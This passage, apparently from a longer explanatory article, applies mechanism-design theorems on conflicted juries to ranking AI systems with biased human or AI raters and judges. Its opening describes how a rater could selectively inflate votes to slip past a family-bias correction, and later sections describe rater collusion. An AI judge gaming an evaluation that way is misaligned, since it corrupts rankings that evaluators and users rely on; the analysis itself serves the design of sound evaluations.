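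Estimating the bias from the current votes, with outsiders judging the same pairs, prevents both tricks. Uniform exaggeration then produces a larger coefficient. But the rater can still exaggerate selectively. Suppose it judges its own system, A, against five rivals equally often, votes honestly on four of them, and inflates A's log-odds by 1 against the closest rival. A single family coefficient will be roughly the average, 0.2. After the correction, A's log-odds against the closest rival are still inflated by about 0.8, enough to make an even match look like a 69% win rate for A in that rater's votes.

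The rater can also judge A's own comparisons honestly but vote against A's closest rival whenever that rival is compared with a third system. F is 0 in those comparisons, so OSCAR has no family term to correct for the bias, and HybridRater's affinity for A doesn't apply either. An evaluator could add a term for every rater and rival, but would need many more votes from outsiders to estimate them. The alternative is to change the rater's incentives, either with rules that prevent it from affecting its own system's rank or with payments for accuracy.

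## Which panels can be made to reveal the correct ranking

If all the raters on a panel want system A in first place whatever its quality, they will put it there under any rules that leave the ranking to them. In *Eliciting Socially Optimal Rankings from Unfair Jurors* (2006), the economist Pablo Amorós worked out which panels a designer can get the correct ranking from. He had gymnastics juries and scholarship committees in mind. Neither he nor the other economists cited below tested these results on AI outputs, so the examples with labs and AI judges extend their theorems to a new setting.

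### Neutral pairs

In Amorós's model, a panel ranks three or more systems. Every rater knows the correct ranking, but the designer cannot verify it. There are no payments, so the raters care only about the final ranking.

A rater's preferences can depend on which ranking is correct. Amorós therefore gives each rater an order of all the possible results, from best to worst, for every ranking that might be correct. A rater with no conflict of interest would always put the correct ranking first, while one with a strong conflict might have nearly the same order whichever ranking was correct.

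Most raters fall somewhere in between, and Amorós describes them pair by pair. Amorós calls A and B an "indifferent pair" for a rater if, given two rankings that are identical except that A and B, which are next to each other, have swapped places, the rater always prefers the one with A and B in the correct order. The name is a little misleading, because the rater does care how A and B are placed. The rater has no favourite between them, and so is neutral for the pair.

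Suppose a rater who is neutral for A and B knows that the correct ranking is A, B, C. The rater then prefers C, A, B to C, B, A, even though both have C in the wrong place. If the correct ranking were B, C, A, the rater would prefer C, B, A instead. This modest requirement doesn't determine how the rater compares A, C, B with B, C, A, because A and B are not neighbours in those rankings.

A rater can have several enemies and several *friends*, Amorós's word for systems the rater wants ranked high whatever their quality. The rater is not neutral between a friend and an enemy, or between either of them and any other system, but can be neutral between two friends. For example, an engineer who wants both of her employer's models at the top may still want the better one first.

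### Why every pair needs a neutral rater

No rules can implement the correct ranking unless every pair of systems has at least one rater who is neutral for it. This is the condition of minimal impartiality. To prove it, Amorós compares two situations that differ only in which of two systems is better, and shows that the raters may want the same results in both. With three systems, the proof goes like this:

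1. Suppose that no rater is neutral for A and B. In one situation the correct ranking is A, B, C, and in the other it is B, A, C.
2. Both rankings put A above C and B above C. A rater who is neutral for either of those pairs therefore wants the same order for it in both situations.
3. Nothing obliges any rater to want A and B in their correct order. Some may want A above B in both situations, and others may want B above A in both. So every rater's order of the possible results can be the same in both situations.
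4. Raters choose their reports according to what they want. If their wishes are the same, any reports that form an equilibrium in one situation also form one in the other.
5. If the rules work, some equilibrium in the first situation produces A, B, C. The same reports are an equilibrium in the second situation, where A, B, C is wrong, so the rules fail there.

With more systems, A and B are neighbours in a longer ranking and the argument is the same.

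The proof applies to any rules, whether the raters report at once or in turn, and to any method of reasoning that depends only on how they order the outcomes, such as Nash equilibrium or backward induction. To get around it, a designer would have to change what the raters want, for example by paying them for accuracy, or find a way to check quality directly.

A panel that fails the condition may still get the ranking right, but the designer can't guarantee that for every set of wishes the raters might have. Cohere's annotators, for example, would count as neutral between Command A and GPT-4.5, regardless of who paid them, if the designer could rely on them to put the two in the correct order.

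### Two, three and four labs

If labs A and B each send one rater, the panel cannot reliably rank their two systems. Neither rater is neutral for the pair. A's rater wants A's system first and B's rater wants B's first, whichever is better, so their votes carry no information about quality. Adding an outsider who is neutral for the pair solves the problem, but the designer could then ask only the outsider.

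With three labs, one rater each and no enemies, the condition holds because each lab's rater is neutral between the other two labs. But each pair has only one neutral rater, so a single enemy is enough to make the condition fail, as in the earlier example.

The three AA-Briefcase judges resemble this panel. If each favours only its own family, every pair of submissions has at least one neutral judge. But Artificial Analysis draws judges at random, so it can pick one with a stake even when a neutral judge is available. Code2Video-AA has only one judge, a Gemini model. If it favours its own family, comparisons between Gemini models and models from other families have no neutral judge.

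With four labs, how the enemies are distributed among the raters matters more than how many there are. *Eliciting the deserving winner in the presence of enemies* (Amorós, 2025) compares two juries, each with four candidates and one juror per candidate. In the first, A's juror has B as an enemy, B's has C, C's has A, and D's has none. In the second, A's juror has D as an enemy, B's has C, and the other two have none. These juries choose a single winner, but we can check the pairs in the same way for a full ranking.

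| Pair | Neutral raters in the first panel | Neutral raters in the second panel |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | D's | C's and D's |
| A and C | D's | D's |
| A and D | B's | B's and C's |
| B and C | D's | A's and D's |
| B and D | C's | C's |
| C and D | A's | none |

The first panel passes and the second fails, even though the second has fewer hostile raters (two against three) and more neutral entries (eight against six). The second fails because none of its raters is neutral between C and D. C's and D's own raters have a stake in that pair, A's rater wants D to lose, and B's rater wants C to lose.

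The raters can then have the same preferences whether C or D is the best system. A's rater may rank the possible winners A, C, B, D, and B's rater may rank them B, D, A, C. C's rater may prefer C, then D, then the others, and D's rater D, then C, then the others. These preferences are all allowed in both cases, so no rules can guarantee that the better of C and D wins.

Amorós also gives two quick tests for juries of this kind. A panel passes if at least three of its raters have no enemies, because any pair of systems includes at most two of those raters' own. A panel fails if all but one of a system's rivals have that system as an enemy. Suppose ten labs each send a rater, and eight of the nine challengers want the market leader ranked low. Then no rater is neutral between the leader and the ninth challenger.

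### The designer has to know who is neutral

In 2006 Amorós also proved that the designer must know which rater on the panel is neutral for each pair of outputs, and can't rely on the protocol to find out.

The simplest example comes from *Picking the Winners* (Amorós, 2009), which deals with competitions that have one or more winners. Three raters have to choose the best of systems A, B and C. Rater 3 always wants A to win. The designer knows that either rater 1 or rater 2 is neutral for A and B, but not which, so the truth could be either of these:

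- A is the best system, rater 1 is neutral, and rater 2 favours B over A.
- B is the best system, rater 2 is neutral, and rater 1 favours A over B.

In both cases, raters 1 and 3 may want A to win, with B as their second choice, while rater 2 wants B to win, with A second. C is everyone's last choice. Since the raters want the same things in both cases, any set of rules has the same equilibria, and the designer can't tell whether A or B deserves to win.

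Asking the raters who is biased would not help the designer, because their answers would be reports too. In both cases rater 1 wants A to win and will say whatever helps A, most likely that rater 2 is biased. Rater 2 will say the same about rater 1. The argument also works for full rankings if the correct ranking is A, B, C in one case and B, A, C in the other.

*Eliciting socially optimal rankings from unfair jurors* (Amorós 2009), the published version of the 2006 paper, describes these informational requirements as strong, but they are weaker than they may sound. The designer needs to know of only one neutral rater for each pair, and doesn't need to know what the other raters want for that pair. If A's rater is neutral for every pair that doesn't include A, it makes no difference to the theorem whether A is the rater's friend or enemy.

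The impossibility also depends on how little the designer knows. In the example, the designer knows only that *one* of two raters is neutral for A and B. If the designer knew that at least two of the three raters were neutral for that pair, the raters' preferences could not be the same in both cases, because at least two would prefer A to B in one case and at least two would prefer B to A in the other. This removes the obstacle in the proof, but the designer would still have to find a protocol that works.

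Knowing the general pattern of the ties can help in the same way. Suppose each of three raters favours a different lab and has no enemies, but the designer doesn't know who favours which lab. Each rater's first choice is then the lab they favour, so different ties always produce different first choices. In 2025, Amorós left it to future work to design a protocol that gives jurors a reason to reveal their friends and enemies.

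*Eliciting the socially optimal allocation from responsible agents* (Doğan, 2017) studies a related problem, in which a designer allocates objects among people. Some of these people are "responsible", meaning that when their own object is not at stake, they prefer an allocation closer to the best one. Doğan found that three responsible people are enough to reach the best allocation in Nash equilibrium, as reported in *Conditions on the jury for the natural implementation of the deserving winner of a contest* (Amorós, 2014). Nobody has shown that this result extends to rankings with enemies.

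### When these conditions are enough

If the panel has at least three raters, the two necessary conditions are also sufficient for Nash equilibrium. This means that if the designer knows a neutral rater for every pair of outputs, there are rules under which every Nash equilibrium produces the correct ranking. Amorós proved this by constructing a protocol in which all the raters report at the same time.

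The economist Eric Maskin's standard theorem on Nash implementation can't be used here because it requires a condition called *no veto power*. Under that condition, if all raters but one have the same favourite result, that result must be the right one. On a conflicted panel, two of three raters may well share a favourite that is wrong.

Under backward induction, the conditions a panel must meet depend on whether it chooses a winner or a full ranking. Amorós (2025) assumes at least four systems with one rater each. Each rater wants its own system to win and has at most one enemy, which the designer knows. When these raters speak in turn, minimal impartiality is necessary and sufficient for choosing the best system.

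Protocols that elicit full rankings by backward induction have so far required panels whose raters have no enemies. *Implementing optimal scholarship assignments via backward induction* (Amorós, 2023) gives protocols for advisers who favour their own students and are impartial towards the rest. *A natural mechanism for eliciting rankings when jurors have favorites* (Adachi, 2014) covers raters with friends but not raters with enemies. Minimal impartiality is still necessary for a full ranking when raters have enemies, but these papers don't show that it is sufficient for backward induction.

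Making truth-telling a dominant strategy is much more demanding. In *Picking the Winners*, Amorós shows that it requires at least one rater who is neutral for every pair, and that the designer must know who this is. The designer could then let that rater decide alone and would not need a panel.

All these results assume that the raters agree on which system is best or on the whole ranking. Amorós (2018) proved in *Aggregating experts' opinions to select the winner of a competition* that when raters disagree, one neutral rater per pair is no longer enough for any rule that follows the majority's honest opinion.

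### What raters need to disclose

The designer needs to know raters' conflicts of interest to write rules that rely on the right rater for each pair of systems, whereas organisations usually ask about conflicts to decide whom to exclude. For each pair, the designer has to ask whether the rater would like one system to finish above the other regardless of quality. A form that covers only employers and shareholdings would identify most of the systems a rater is biased towards, but it could miss one they are biased against, such as a system from a former employer they left on bad terms.

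The designer doesn't have to know every rater's ties. Twenty systems form 190 pairs, but three raters from three different labs can cover all of them if those raters have no other friends or enemies. Investigating three raters thoroughly may therefore be better than sending everyone a short questionnaire.

If a designer is unsure whether a rater is neutral about a pair, they should assume the rater is not. The Nash theorem holds whatever a rater wants for pairs outside the known neutral ones, so wrongly leaving a pair off a rater's list of neutral pairs does no harm as long as another rater is known to be neutral about it. Wrongly adding a pair is more dangerous. If A's rater secretly owns shares in C, a three-lab panel has no neutral rater for B and C, and the designer will trust the wrong person. The designer therefore needs evidence of neutrality from outside the protocol, such as contracts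 or share registers. A penalty for false declarations might also help by giving raters a reason to care about more than the ranking.

A known bias can be useful because it helps the designer predict what the rater will do. The general protocols for Nash equilibrium are rather abstract, and many economists would prefer rules under which each rater names the best system and honest answers form an equilibrium. Minimal impartiality is not enough for such simple rules. With three raters, three systems and simultaneous reports, Amorós found that the designer also needs to know one rater's friend or two raters' enemies. If the raters speak in turn, one known friend or one known enemy is enough for three systems, according to *Subgame perfect implementation of the deserving winner of a competition with natural mechanisms* (Amorós, 2015). Removing every rater with a declared tie could therefore make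 the designer's task harder.

A rater can have ties to several systems. Suppose the company that owns lab A also has a large stake in lab B. A's rater may then want B to finish above C, so the three-lab panel loses its only neutral rater for B and C, even though the raters still have three different employers. The designer therefore has to check who owns each lab as well as who employs each rater. Amorós extends the necessary condition to jurors with several friends and enemies, but leaves open whether his turn-taking protocol also works for them.

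AI judges can have a similar tie through a common base model. Suppose labs A and C both built their judges by fine-tuning B's open-weight model, and both judges inherited a preference for B's outputs strong enough to outweigh quality. All three judges then favour B, so C's judge is no longer neutral between A and B, and A's is no longer neutral between B and C. Only the pair A and C still has a neutral judge, which is B's. The designer would need to know which base model each judge came from, and perhaps whose outputs its developer trained it on. Awuni and colleagues had only one judge per family, so their results don't show how much of a family bias would survive another company's fine-tuning.

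The impossibility result applies to AI judges even if they don't act strategically. If each judge's verdict on A and B stays the same regardless of which is better, no way of combining the verdicts can recover the truth. The positive results are harder to apply to AI judges, because they require raters who respond to the rules.

Amorós's definition also treats a judge as either neutral or not neutral about a pair, but the biases that researchers have measured in AI judges are often mild. A judge that gives models from its own family seven extra percentage points still responds to quality, so an evaluator can learn something from its verdicts even on a pair for which it isn't neutral.

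## Protocols in which all raters report at once

The simplest protocols collect every rater's report at the same time, so no rater can react to another's. Amorós, Corchón and Moreno (2002) asked which of these protocols produce the correct ranking in *The Scholarship Assignment Problem*. They considered a committee of advisers who rank students for scholarships. Each adviser has one student among the applicants, and all the advisers know the correct ranking. Here too, the examples with AI labs apply theorems about committees of people.

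With labs in place of advisers, the raters have the same preferences as in the earlier three-lab example: each cares first about its own system's place and then about the correct order of the others. Nobody has an enemy. With three systems, these assumptions settle every comparison a rater could make. If the correct ranking is A, B, C (ABC for short), the raters order the six possible results like this:

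| | A's rater | B's rater | C's rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | ABC | BAC | CAB |
| Second | ACB | BCA | CBA |
| Third | BAC | ABC | ACB |
| Fourth | CAB | CBA | BCA |
| Fifth | BCA | ACB | ABC |
| Worst | CBA | CAB | BAC |

### How familiar voting rules go wrong

Suppose each rater votes for one of the six rankings and the ranking with the most votes wins. If all three vote for CBA, no rater can change the result alone, because CBA would still have two of the three votes. The votes are therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though CBA is the reverse of the correct ranking. Any wrong ranking can win this way when there are three or more raters.

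This rule also has wrong equilibria in which A's rater votes honestly, rather than for the result it likes least. The table shows that B's and C's raters both prefer BCA to the correct ranking. Suppose they both vote for BCA, A's rater votes for ABC, and the designer breaks ties alphabetically. BCA wins by two votes to one, which puts the best system last. If B's rater switches to its favourite, BAC, three rankings have one vote each and ABC wins the tie, but B's rater likes ABC less than BCA. C's rater can't gain by switching either.

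In a Borda count of five systems, each rater gives five points to the system they rank first, four to the second, and so on down to one. Amorós and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which the correct ranking is A, B, C, D, E but every rater gives B five points. B finishes with 25 points and A with 18. If A's rater gives A five points and B only one, B still wins by 21 to 19. C's and D's raters would like A and B in the correct order, but the closest result either can produce alone is 21 to 20, with B still ahead.

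A second version of the Borda count, in which raters give points to whole rankings, also fails. With three systems, each rater gives six points to their top-placed ranking, down to one point for the last. In the paper's example, all three raters give six points to BCA, an incorrect ranking. Even if A's rater instead gave BCA one point and the correct ranking six, BCA would still win by 13 to 12.

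An evaluator who adds up scores from 0 to 10 runs into the same problem. In the next example the correct ranking is A, B, C, D:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from A's rater | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Score from B's rater | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Score from C's rater | 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Score from D's rater | 5 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 40 | 14 | 10 |
| Total without highest and lowest | 10 | 20 | 4 | 0 |

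B finishes first on the plain totals, and no single rater can gain by changing its scores. For example, if C's rater gave A zero, A would still have 15 points to C's 14. Some judged sports drop each competitor's highest and lowest scores to limit this kind of favouritism. Amorós and colleagues state that this rule has the same weakness, as the scores in the table show. B still beats A by 20 to 10, and a single rater who gives B a zero has no effect because the rule drops that score.

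The scoring example depends on A's rater giving its rival full marks. If A's rater gave B a zero, B would still lead by 30 to 20, but C's rater could then put A first, and would want to, by giving A 10 and B zero. The example proves that adding up scores can't guarantee the correct ranking, but it doesn't show that real panels would often get the ranking wrong. The bargain between B's and C's raters under plurality voting is more worrying because both labs gain from it.

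### Why truth can't be a dominant strategy for three raters

Ideally, honesty would be a dominant strategy for every rater. A theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite rules this out for most elections, unless one voter decides everything. But the theorem assumes that voters may have any preferences, and here only two of the 720 ways to order the six rankings from best to worst are possible for each rater. A's rater, for example, has one order if B is better than C and another if C is better than B. This restriction might leave room for a rule that makes honesty dominant.

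Amorós and colleagues prove that no rules in this case can both give every rater a dominant strategy and always publish the correct ranking. If some rules did, A's rater would have one best message when B is better than C, "B over C", and another when C is better than B, "C over B". The other raters' messages can be named in the same way. Six of the eight combinations of messages match a possible correct ranking, so the rules must publish that ranking. The other two are cycles, which honest raters would never send, but the rules still have to produce some ranking if they arrive.

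Take the cycle in which A's rater sends "B over C", B's sends "C over A" and C's sends "A over B".

1. The published ranking can't have A first. If the correct ranking is CAB, the honest messages are "C over B", "C over A" and "A over B", and A comes second. By switching to "B over C", A's rater would create the cycle and take first place.
2. It can't have B first. If the correct ranking is ABC, the honest messages are "B over C", "A over C" and "A over B", and B comes second. B's rater would create the cycle by switching to "C over A".
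3. It can't have C first. If the correct ranking is BCA, the honest messages are "B over C", "C over A" and "B over A", and C comes second. C's rater would create the cycle by switching to "A over B".

Every ranking puts A, B or C first, so the designer has no ranking left to publish. Publishing no ranking after a cycle doesn't help either, because a rater may then lie to avoid the cycle, as the earlier three-lab example showed.

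The proof covers only three raters. With four labs, every pair of systems has two neutral raters instead of one, so a single lie shows up as a disagreement and the proof no longer works as written. The closest result for larger panels is a theorem in *Picking the Winners* that dominant strategies require a known rater who is neutral for every pair, but it concerns choosing winners rather than rankings. Amorós states the theorem for any number of raters, but his written proof works through a case with three raters, three systems and one winner. These papers leave open whether raters from four or more labs could have dominant strategies for a full ranking.

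### Two rules that work in Nash equilibrium

If the designer accepts Nash equilibrium as the solution concept, Amorós and colleagues have a fairly simple rule for three raters. Each rater assigns the other two raters' systems different places from first to third and does not place its own. The designer then sorts the systems by the better of the two places each received. If two systems tie, the rater whose system is not tied decides which of the two ranks higher. If all three tie, the designer publishes a ranking fixed in advance.

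Suppose the correct ranking is ABC and B's and C's raters try their bargain again. C's rater puts B first and A third, while B's rater puts C second and A third. A's rater honestly puts B second and C third. The best place each output receives is first for B, second for C and third for A, so the result is BCA.

This time the bargain doesn't hold. B is first whatever B's rater says, so B's rater does better by putting A second and C third, which changes the result to BAC. C is now last whatever C's rater says, so C's rater gains nothing by helping B. It prefers to put A first and B second, which changes the result to ABC. No rater can then improve its position.

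The reason is that no rater can change the places its own system receives. Amorós and colleagues leave out the full proof but give the intuition that when two systems are in the wrong order, the third system's rater can correct the order without its own system losing its place.

They couldn't extend this rule to larger panels, because it isn't clear who should break ties. Their rule for four or more systems uses only four raters, however many systems there are. D's rater ranks all the systems except D. Since this can't affect D's place, honesty is a dominant strategy for D's rater. The raters of A, B and C each name a place for D, and the designer combines their answers as follows:

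- If all three name the same place, D goes last.
- If they don't all agree but at least one names last place, D gets the best place named.
- If nobody names last place and exactly two agree, D gets the worst place named.
- If nobody names last place and all three differ, D gets the middle one.

Every Nash equilibrium of this rule gives the correct ranking, but reaching it can require some raters to report falsely. Suppose the correct ranking is A, D, B, C. If the raters of A, B and C all honestly say that D is second, the first line of the rule puts D last. In one equilibrium, A's rater says D is second, B's and C's raters say D is last, and the rule puts D second. Amorós and colleagues concede that the rule isn't intuitive, but say they needed the complications to remove equilibria with wrong rankings. They don't know of a single natural rule that works for every size of panel.

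### A rule for panels with other biases

Both of these rules assume that each rater favours exactly one system and is biased against none. Amorós's 2006 protocol handles a much wider range of biases, provided there are at least three raters and the designer knows, for each pair of systems, a rater who is neutral between them. Each rater submits a ranking and a *permutation*, which is an instruction for rearranging a ranking, such as "swap A and B" or "change nothing". The next step depends on how many rankings agree.

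If everyone submits the same ranking, the designer publishes it. In the three-lab example, all three raters can submit ABC with "change nothing", and ABC is the result.

If all but one rater submit the same ranking, the designer checks whether the dissenter's ranking can be reached from the common one by swapping neighbouring systems, using only pairs for which the dissenter is known to be neutral and never swapping the same pair twice. If it can, the designer adopts the dissenter's ranking. Otherwise the common ranking stands. Suppose the correct ranking is ABC, and everyone submits it except B's rater, who submits BAC. The designer ignores the dissent, because it requires swapping A and B, and B's rater isn't neutral about that pair. A's rater could change the result to ACB, but this would only put B and C in the wrong order. If everyone else submits the wrong ranking BAC, however, C's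 rater can correct it by submitting ABC, and will want to.

In all other cases, the designer takes the first rater's ranking and applies everyone's permutations to it in turn. The bargain between B's and C's raters shows why the rule needs this step. Suppose they both submit BCA and A's rater submits ABC. A's rater is the only dissenter and is trying to move its own system, so BCA stands. B's rater would prefer BAC. If it submits that ranking with the instruction "swap A and B", all three rankings differ. The designer then starts with the ranking from A's rater, ABC, makes the swap and publishes BAC, so B's rater gains by breaking the bargain.

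That isn't an equilibrium either, because C's rater can now add "swap B and C" and get its favourite, CAB. A rater can always find a permutation that produces any ranking it likes, whatever permutations the others have chosen. Since the three raters have three different favourites, at least two of them can always gain by changing their permutations, so three conflicting rankings are never an equilibrium. For other kinds of panel, Amorós proves that whenever the result is wrong, some neutral rater is able and willing to correct a pair.

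### Maskin's mechanism and its critics

This protocol is related to the general mechanism that Eric Maskin designed to show what Nash implementation can achieve. In a standard version, each rater reports everything that matters about the situation, including the correct ranking and all the raters' preferences, along with a result it would like and a whole number. If the reports agree, the designer publishes the result that is right for the reported situation. A lone dissenter gets the result it asks for only if the others' reports imply that it wouldn't gain from that result, so a rater can gain by dissenting only when those reports are false. If the disagreement is wider, the rater who named the highest number chooses the result. Any rater can name a higher number than the others, so wide disagreement is an equilibrium only if the raters already like the result.

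Maskin's mechanism works for the scholarship committee, which meets the no-veto-power condition because no two of its raters share a favourite ranking. The wider class of panels that Amorós studied in 2006 doesn't meet that condition. Critics of mechanisms of this kind, including the economist Matthew Jackson, mainly object that raters have to send very complicated messages, and that the contest over numbers removes bad equilibria by leaving raters with no best choice, which is an unrealistic account of how people would behave. Defenders usually reply that these mechanisms are meant to show what is possible, not for everyday use.

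Amorós's 2006 protocol has simpler messages and uses permutations for the same purpose as a contest over numbers. In a 2014 paper, Amorós places the protocol's published version among mechanisms "à la Maskin". The two scholarship rules use neither device, but they cover fewer kinds of bias.

### Choosing winners instead of a full ranking

Sometimes a designer needs only the best few systems, for instance to make a shortlist for a contract. The raters then need to agree only on which systems belong in the top group, not on their order. For this case, the 2009 working paper behind *Picking the Winners* contains another mechanism related to Maskin's. Each rater submits a set of winners and a number between one and the number of raters.

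Suppose four labs send one rater each and the two best systems are A and B. If all four raters submit A and B with the same number, those two win. If C's rater submits A and C instead, A and B still win, because the two sets differ over B and C and C's rater has a stake in C. But if all four raters plan to submit A and C, A's rater can submit A and B instead. The designer accepts this correction because A's rater is neutral between B and C.

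If the disagreement is wider, the designer divides the sum of the numbers by four, and the remainder decides whose set wins (a remainder of zero counts as the fourth rater). With the numbers 3, 1, 2 and 4, the total is 10 and the remainder is 2, so the second rater's set wins. The third rater could have won by naming 3 instead of 2. Any rater can always win by changing their own number, so the raters can keep overruling one another, as they can with permutations. Amorós proves that the rule works under the same conditions as the 2006 protocol.

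Amorós later found a simple rule for three labs choosing a single winner. Each rater names one system. If all three agree, that system wins. If two agree, the third rater's choice wins unless it is their own lab's system, in which case the majority's choice wins. If all three differ, a system chosen in advance, say A, wins. Suppose B is the best system but all three raters name their own lab's system. A wins by default, but C's rater would prefer B. If C's rater names B instead, B wins because it has two votes and A's rater, the only one who disagrees, has named their own lab's system.

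This rule needs raters with known friends. Amorós gives a different rule for when each rater has a known enemy, and it can choose a system that no rater named. For example, C can win when two raters name A and the third names B. Each rater still only has to name a system, and honesty is still an equilibrium, but a lab that lost to C might reasonably ask the designer to explain the result.

### Raters who would rather not lie

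All these rules assume that raters care only about the result and will lie whenever lying doesn't get them a worse one. Yadav (2016), in *Selecting winners with partially honest jurors*, considers *partially honest* raters, who lie if lying brings a result they prefer but otherwise tell the truth.

Yadav studied how a panel can choose a set of winners when it includes at least two such raters, whose identities the designer doesn't know. If each pair of systems has two neutral raters, at least one of whom is partially honest, then there is a protocol in which the best systems win in every Nash equilibrium. The designer no longer needs to know who is neutral for which pair.

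The earlier impossibility result depended on two situations that no rules could distinguish, because the raters wanted the same outcomes in both. A partially honest rater chooses the true report when two reports lead to the same result. Which report is true differs between the two situations, so such a rater may report differently in each, and the designer may be able to use that difference to distinguish them.

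The conditions are still demanding. A three-lab panel doesn't qualify because it has only one neutral rater for each pair. A four-lab panel without enemies has two for each pair, but at least three of its raters must be partially honest. If two weren't, the other two labs' systems would have no partially honest neutral rater.

Kartik and Tercieux, in *Implementation with Evidence*, find a similar result for social decisions in general. They identify a condition that a rule for choosing outcomes must meet if a designer is to implement it, and show that every rule meets it when people have a small preference for honesty. They prove that the condition is also sufficient in "economic environments". A panel of raters may not be such an environment, because most of its members might share the same wrong favourite.

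A lab's employees seem likely to have some preference for honesty, since they would probably feel uncomfortable telling a pointless lie. Experiments would have to test whether an AI judge has one too. If a judge sincerely overrates outputs from its own model family, a preference for honesty wouldn't make its reports more accurate, because it isn't lying.

### Would raters reach the equilibrium?

In these protocols, each rater reports once, without knowing what the others are reporting, so raters have to guess at each other's reports to reach a Nash equilibrium. Amorós assumes that they do reach one, arguing that jurors usually know each other. That may be true of a gymnastics jury, but a contractor who compares chatbots from home may never learn who the other raters are or what they want.

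Raters can also produce a wrong ranking by aiming for different equilibria, even if each equilibrium leads to the correct one. Take the scholarship rule for four or more systems again, with the correct ranking A, D, B, C. In the equilibrium described above, A's rater says that D is second, while B's and C's raters say that D is last. In another equilibrium, A's rater says last and the other two say second. Both equilibria put D second. But if A's rater follows the first and the others follow the second, all three say second, and the rule puts D last. If A's rater follows the second and the others follow the first, all three say last, and the rule again puts D last.

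The three-rater scholarship rule and the 2006 protocol are safer in this respect, because honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, which gives raters an obvious plan to follow. But the 2006 protocol tolerates only one dissenter. With ten systems there are more than 3.6 million possible rankings, and if two raters each misplace a different pair by accident, the permutations determine the result. The proofs also don't cover equilibria in which some raters choose their reports at random.

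*An Experiment on Nash Implementation* (Cabrales, Charness and Corchón, 2003) tested a modified version of Maskin's mechanism in the laboratory. Participants played in groups of three that met only once, with three possible situations, three possible outcomes and three numbers to choose from. They reached the intended outcome "a large majority of the time", which is better than critics of the mechanism might have expected. A fine for dissenting improved the results further, because it deterred participants who would otherwise have lost nothing by dissenting. By contrast, *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues) found that a well-known mechanism in which participants move in turn failed to produce honest reports in a substantial number of cases.

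The 2003 experiment involved a much simpler task than ranking AI outputs, since even three outputs can be ordered in six ways. Its participants also had no employer whose product was being judged. The experiment suggests that people can handle rules of this kind when the problem is small, but a designer would want to test the rules with the actual raters before relying on them.

The choice of protocol matters even for AI judges that don't respond to the rules. Suppose the correct ranking is ABC and three judges always put their own family's system first and the other two in the correct order. Under the 2006 protocol, they submit ABC, BAC and CAB, each with "change nothing". The designer publishes the first judge's ranking, so the winner depends on which judge is listed first. Under the three-rater scholarship rule, each judge would put the better of the other two systems second and the worse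 one third. A and B tie, C's judge breaks the tie in A's favour, and the designer publishes ABC. The rule produces the correct ranking without strategic reasoning by the judges because they never report where their own systems belong.

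## Protocols in which raters speak in turn

When raters speak in turn, each hears the earlier answers and only has to predict the later ones. Turn-taking can still produce the wrong ranking, as it did in the earlier three-lab example. Economists have designed protocols that avoid this problem for juries and scholarship committees whose members all know the correct answer. Continuing the lab example extends their theorems to a new setting.

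### Name another lab or pass

Suppose labs A, B, C and D each send one rater, and the designer only needs to know which system is best. *A natural mechanism to choose the deserving winner* (Amorós, 2011) proposes a simple protocol. The raters take turns naming a winner in a fixed order, say A, B, C, then D. If a rater names another lab's system, that system wins and the game ends. If a rater names their own lab's system, the turn passes to the next rater. If the turn reaches D's rater, whichever system they name wins, even if it is D's own.

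Each rater most wants its own system to win and, failing that, wants the best system to win. No rater is set against any particular system. The designer doesn't know which of the remaining systems a rater prefers.

Solving the game starts with the last turn, when D's rater names D whichever system is best. C's rater can't make C win, because passing lets D's rater elect D, and naming another system elects that system. If A, B or D is best, C's rater makes sure the best system wins. If C is best, C's rater chooses its favorite of the other three, which the designer can't predict. The table shows which system wins once the turn reaches each rater.

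| Best system | D's rater | C's rater | B's rater | A's rater (start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | D | A | A | A |
| B | D | B | B | B |
| C | D | A, B or D | B or C | C |
| D | D | D | D | D |

The only difficult case is when C is best. If C's rater would choose B, B's rater passes and B wins. If C's rater would choose A or D, B can't win, so B's rater names C instead of passing. A's rater therefore can't get A elected by passing, and does best by making sure C wins.

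The game can be very short. If A is best, A's rater passes and B's rater names A. If another system is best, A's rater can name it at once. C's and D's raters may never speak, but before passing, A's rater has to consider what they would do.

In a larger panel, the additional raters speak before these four. The best system will win once the last four raters have spoken, so an earlier rater can make its own system win only if that system is best. If its system is not best, the rater has no reason to stop the best system from winning. The raters can therefore speak in any order.

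### Three labs

The same rules can fail with three labs. Suppose A's rater speaks first, then B's, then C's. B is the best system, and B's rater prefers A to C. If the turn reached C's rater, that rater would name C. B's rater therefore can't get B chosen, and names A to keep C from winning. A's rater foresees this and passes, so A wins. In a four-lab panel, another rater would speak before A's and would name B.

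*Subgame perfect implementation of the deserving winner of a competition with natural mechanisms* (Amorós, 2015) contains a protocol that works for three labs. C's rater speaks first:

- If it names A or B, that system wins.
- If it names C, A's rater can agree or disagree. If A's rater disagrees, B wins.
- If A's rater agrees, B's rater can also agree, in which case C wins, or disagree, in which case A wins.

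Suppose C is best. B's rater would rather elect C than A, and A's rater would rather elect C than B, so both agree and C wins. If A is best, B's rater would disagree and elect A, so A's rater has reason to agree with C's rater and let the turn pass to B's rater. C's rater can't get C elected, and A wins.

If B is best, B wins whichever of the other two systems its rater prefers. If B's rater prefers A, then A's rater would agree with a claim that C should win, in order to get A elected. C's rater prevents this by naming B at the start. If B's rater prefers C, then A's rater would disagree with the claim that C should win, which would elect B.

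The designer has to know that C's rater favours C, but doesn't need to know whether the other two raters have friends, as long as A's rater is neutral between B and C and B's rater is neutral between A and C. Amorós proves that if the designer knows only one rater's friend, that rater has to speak first.

He also proves that the designer needs this information. Suppose the designer knows only that rater 1 is neutral between B and C, rater 2 between A and C, and rater 3 between A and B. They speak in that order, each names a system, and honest answers have to be an equilibrium. Consider what can happen after rater 1 names C:

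1. Suppose C is best. If rater 2 also names C, then C must win whatever rater 3 says, because rater 3 may like C least. If rater 2 names another system, B must not be able to win, because raters 2 and 3 may both like B most and would elect it. This leaves only A or C as the winner.
2. Suppose A is best but rater 1 likes it least and falsely names C. If rater 3 could always elect C, it might do so, and rater 1 would gain by lying. Some answer from rater 2 must therefore elect A whatever rater 3 says.
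3. Suppose B is best but raters 1 and 2 both like A most. Rater 1 falsely names C, rater 2 gives the answer that guarantees A's election, and A wins.

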